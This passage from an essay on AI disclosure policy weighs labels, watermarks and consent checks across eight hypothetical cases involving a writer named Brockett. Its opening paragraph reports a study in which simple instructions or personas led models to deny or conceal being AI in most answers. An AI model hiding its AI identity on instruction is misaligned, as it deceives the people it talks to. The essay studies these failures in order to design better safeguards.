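**Can the user easily remove the disclosure?** Gausen and colleagues tested six models on text, with 20 ways of asking whether they were AI and 35 sets of instructions. When told only to be a helpful assistant, most models almost always said they were AI. Giving them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most of them. Telling them never to say they were AI cut it to below 1.5% for all six. Adding an instruction always to disclose when asked still left the rate below 25%. The models are old, and the researchers asked only single questions in English, but the results suggest that developers have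 to train models to disclose instead of relying on an instruction. If a disclosure is easy to remove and the misuse would be serious, the system should check permission or refuse.

A wrong default can harm satire, fiction and privacy. A large label can ruin a joke, and a refusal prevents it. Frequent reminders spoil a story that the user knows is invented. Notices can also reveal too much about the user.

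Many of the facts a system has are most useful to its own user. Telling a journalist that a quotation has no source takes almost no effort and leaves him free to decide what to print. A system can therefore be strict about what it tells users while giving them more freedom over what they disclose to others.

### The eight cases

The table applies the tests to the eight cases about Brockett. Its last column marks where the four positions would give different answers.

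| Case | What the system does unasked | What the user may change | What no label cures | Where the positions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography | Gives a source for any accusation of wrongdoing and leaves out accusations without one | Length, tone and which sources to search | A false accusation that readers believe | User choice might allow an unsourced claim with a warning. |
| The quotation | Uses quotation marks only for words that match a source, and otherwise leaves a gap | The journalist can supply her real words or ask for a marked placeholder. | Her name on words she never said | All four agree. |
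| The letter | Adds no visible notice, but keeps any hidden mark | Whether to tell the translator | The loss of her own effort, if the translator wanted that | Strict enforcement would add a visible notice. |
| The email | States that Brockett's AI agent wrote it and that she has not read it | The wording. She can also read and approve the message herself. | A reply she would not have given | User choice would let her remove the notice. |
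| The advert | Refuses to clone her voice without checking permission, then adds a spoken notice | The notice's wording, once she has agreed | The use of her voice without consent | Enforcing a label alone would allow the clone. User choice would take the chain's word that she agreed. |
| The satire | Makes the video with a hidden mark and a small visible label | Whether the label goes on screen, in the credits or beside the video | Her objection to software making her perform | Consent first would refuse. |
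| The chat | States once that it is a simulation, and admits to being AI if asked | Whether to see further reminders | A line that somebody later posts as hers | Consent first would refuse a cloned voice, and some versions would also refuse typed chat. |
| The story | Writes it, with a hidden mark where the text can carry one | Whether to tell readers that AI wrote it | Competition from cheap imitations | Enforcement would label the book. A consent registry would refuse unless she had opted in. |

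The four positions agree about the quotation because the notice goes to the journalist, who needs it in order to take responsibility. The notice also protects Brockett without requiring anyone to estimate harm or find out what she agreed to. If the journalist wants a placeholder while he waits for her reply, the system can write one and label it as invented, with the label inside the quotation marks.

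The letter and the email get different defaults because Brockett read only the letter. A stricter provider could also add the email's notice to messages she approved too quickly to have read.

An AI agent that is only asking a clinic about a treatment should be able to withhold its user's name, as long as it discloses that it is AI and names the user before making a booking or a promise. The European Commission's guidelines contain no such exception, so a provider in the EU would take a legal risk by offering this option.

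The satire is the hardest case. Refusing to make the video would block a joke that courts would probably protect, but a short clip from it could pass as real. A hidden mark that survives cropping is therefore worth enforcing, and the comedian can reasonably decide where the visible label goes.

The system should be stricter if the comedian asks for a calm, realistic video in which Brockett confesses to plagiarism. Viewers would see no sign of a joke, and in experiments, fake confessions influenced people even after a specific warning. The system can tell the two videos apart because the request describes the scene.

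Kirkpatrick's specific right concerns biometric features such as the face and voice, so a spoken chat in a clone of Brockett's voice would infringe it, but a typed chat with an imitation of her does not clearly do so. The tests also give different results for the two, because a recording of the voice could circulate outside the conversation and fool somebody, while a typed line has no more authority than anything else a stranger might post. The cloned voice should therefore need the same permission as the advert. If the chat app has a share button, the text or image it exports can include the notice.

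People who want consent first would disagree about the ghost story. Hutiri and colleagues' system would refuse unless Brockett had opted in, while Kirkpatrick's right would not cover written style. Without Brockett's name on the cover, few readers would take the story for hers, and refusing would block an ordinary kind of literary borrowing. The writer can decide whether to disclose, but the system should not help him publish the story as Brockett's.

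### Objections to defaults

People can download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and retrain them to drop any disclosure. EU law only partly limits this, because Article 50 applies to providers of open-source AI systems but not to people who release only a component, such as a model. The Commission encourages those people to build in marks. Anyone determined to fake Brockett's voice can therefore avoid the defaults.

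This objection is stronger against the claim that defaults will stop fraud than against defaults for honest users. Nobody meant to spread the false biography or the invented quotation, and the journalist would probably have used an ordinary commercial chatbot and welcomed the warning. Closed models were also easy to stop from making disclosures in Gausen and colleagues' tests, so developers could improve a great deal without solving the problem of open weights.

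A more serious worry is that cautious systems will block biography and criticism. The rule for the biography limits this risk because it applies only to factual accusations and depends on whether they have a source. For example, a reviewer does not need a source to get help explaining why Brockett's last novel is dull.

Consent registries could block much more, since few people would agree to be mocked. If permission checks applied only to realistic voices and video, they would not block written parody or drawn caricature. They would still hinder some legitimate work, such as a documentary that recreates the voice of a dead person with no known heirs. A provider would need staff to review such requests.

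Models also cannot verify consent by themselves. Several voice-cloning products have accepted a ticked box as proof of permission. A recording of the speaker reading a new sentence is better evidence because it shows that the speaker is probably taking part, but it does not show that Brockett agreed to advertise loyalty cards. A registry could record which uses she allows, but Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody has established how accurate such checks would be, who should run the registry or how to stop people from gaming it. Stronger checks would also require companies to collect more faces, voices and identity documents.

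The best default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing to clone a voice without good evidence of permission will frustrate some people who have permission, but a convincing clone is hard to take back. By contrast, if someone who claims to be Brockett asks for a draft statement about libraries, the system can write it without checking who she is. An impostor could type a fake statement unaided in a minute, so refusing would mostly inconvenience the real Brockett.

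Marks on plain text are fragile, and rewriting can weaken a watermark. The invented quotation is too short to hold a watermark, and the Commission does not require marks on single words or captions. Older systems had until 2 December to add marks, so there has been little time to see how well they last.

For text, it makes more sense to put the disclosure where someone will read it before passing the text on. It could be a source beside an accusation, a line at the top of an email, or a note inside a placeholder quotation. The user can delete any of these, but only knowingly. If Brockett sued over the quotation, a deleted note reading "invented, replace before publishing" would be strong evidence that the journalist knew it was false.
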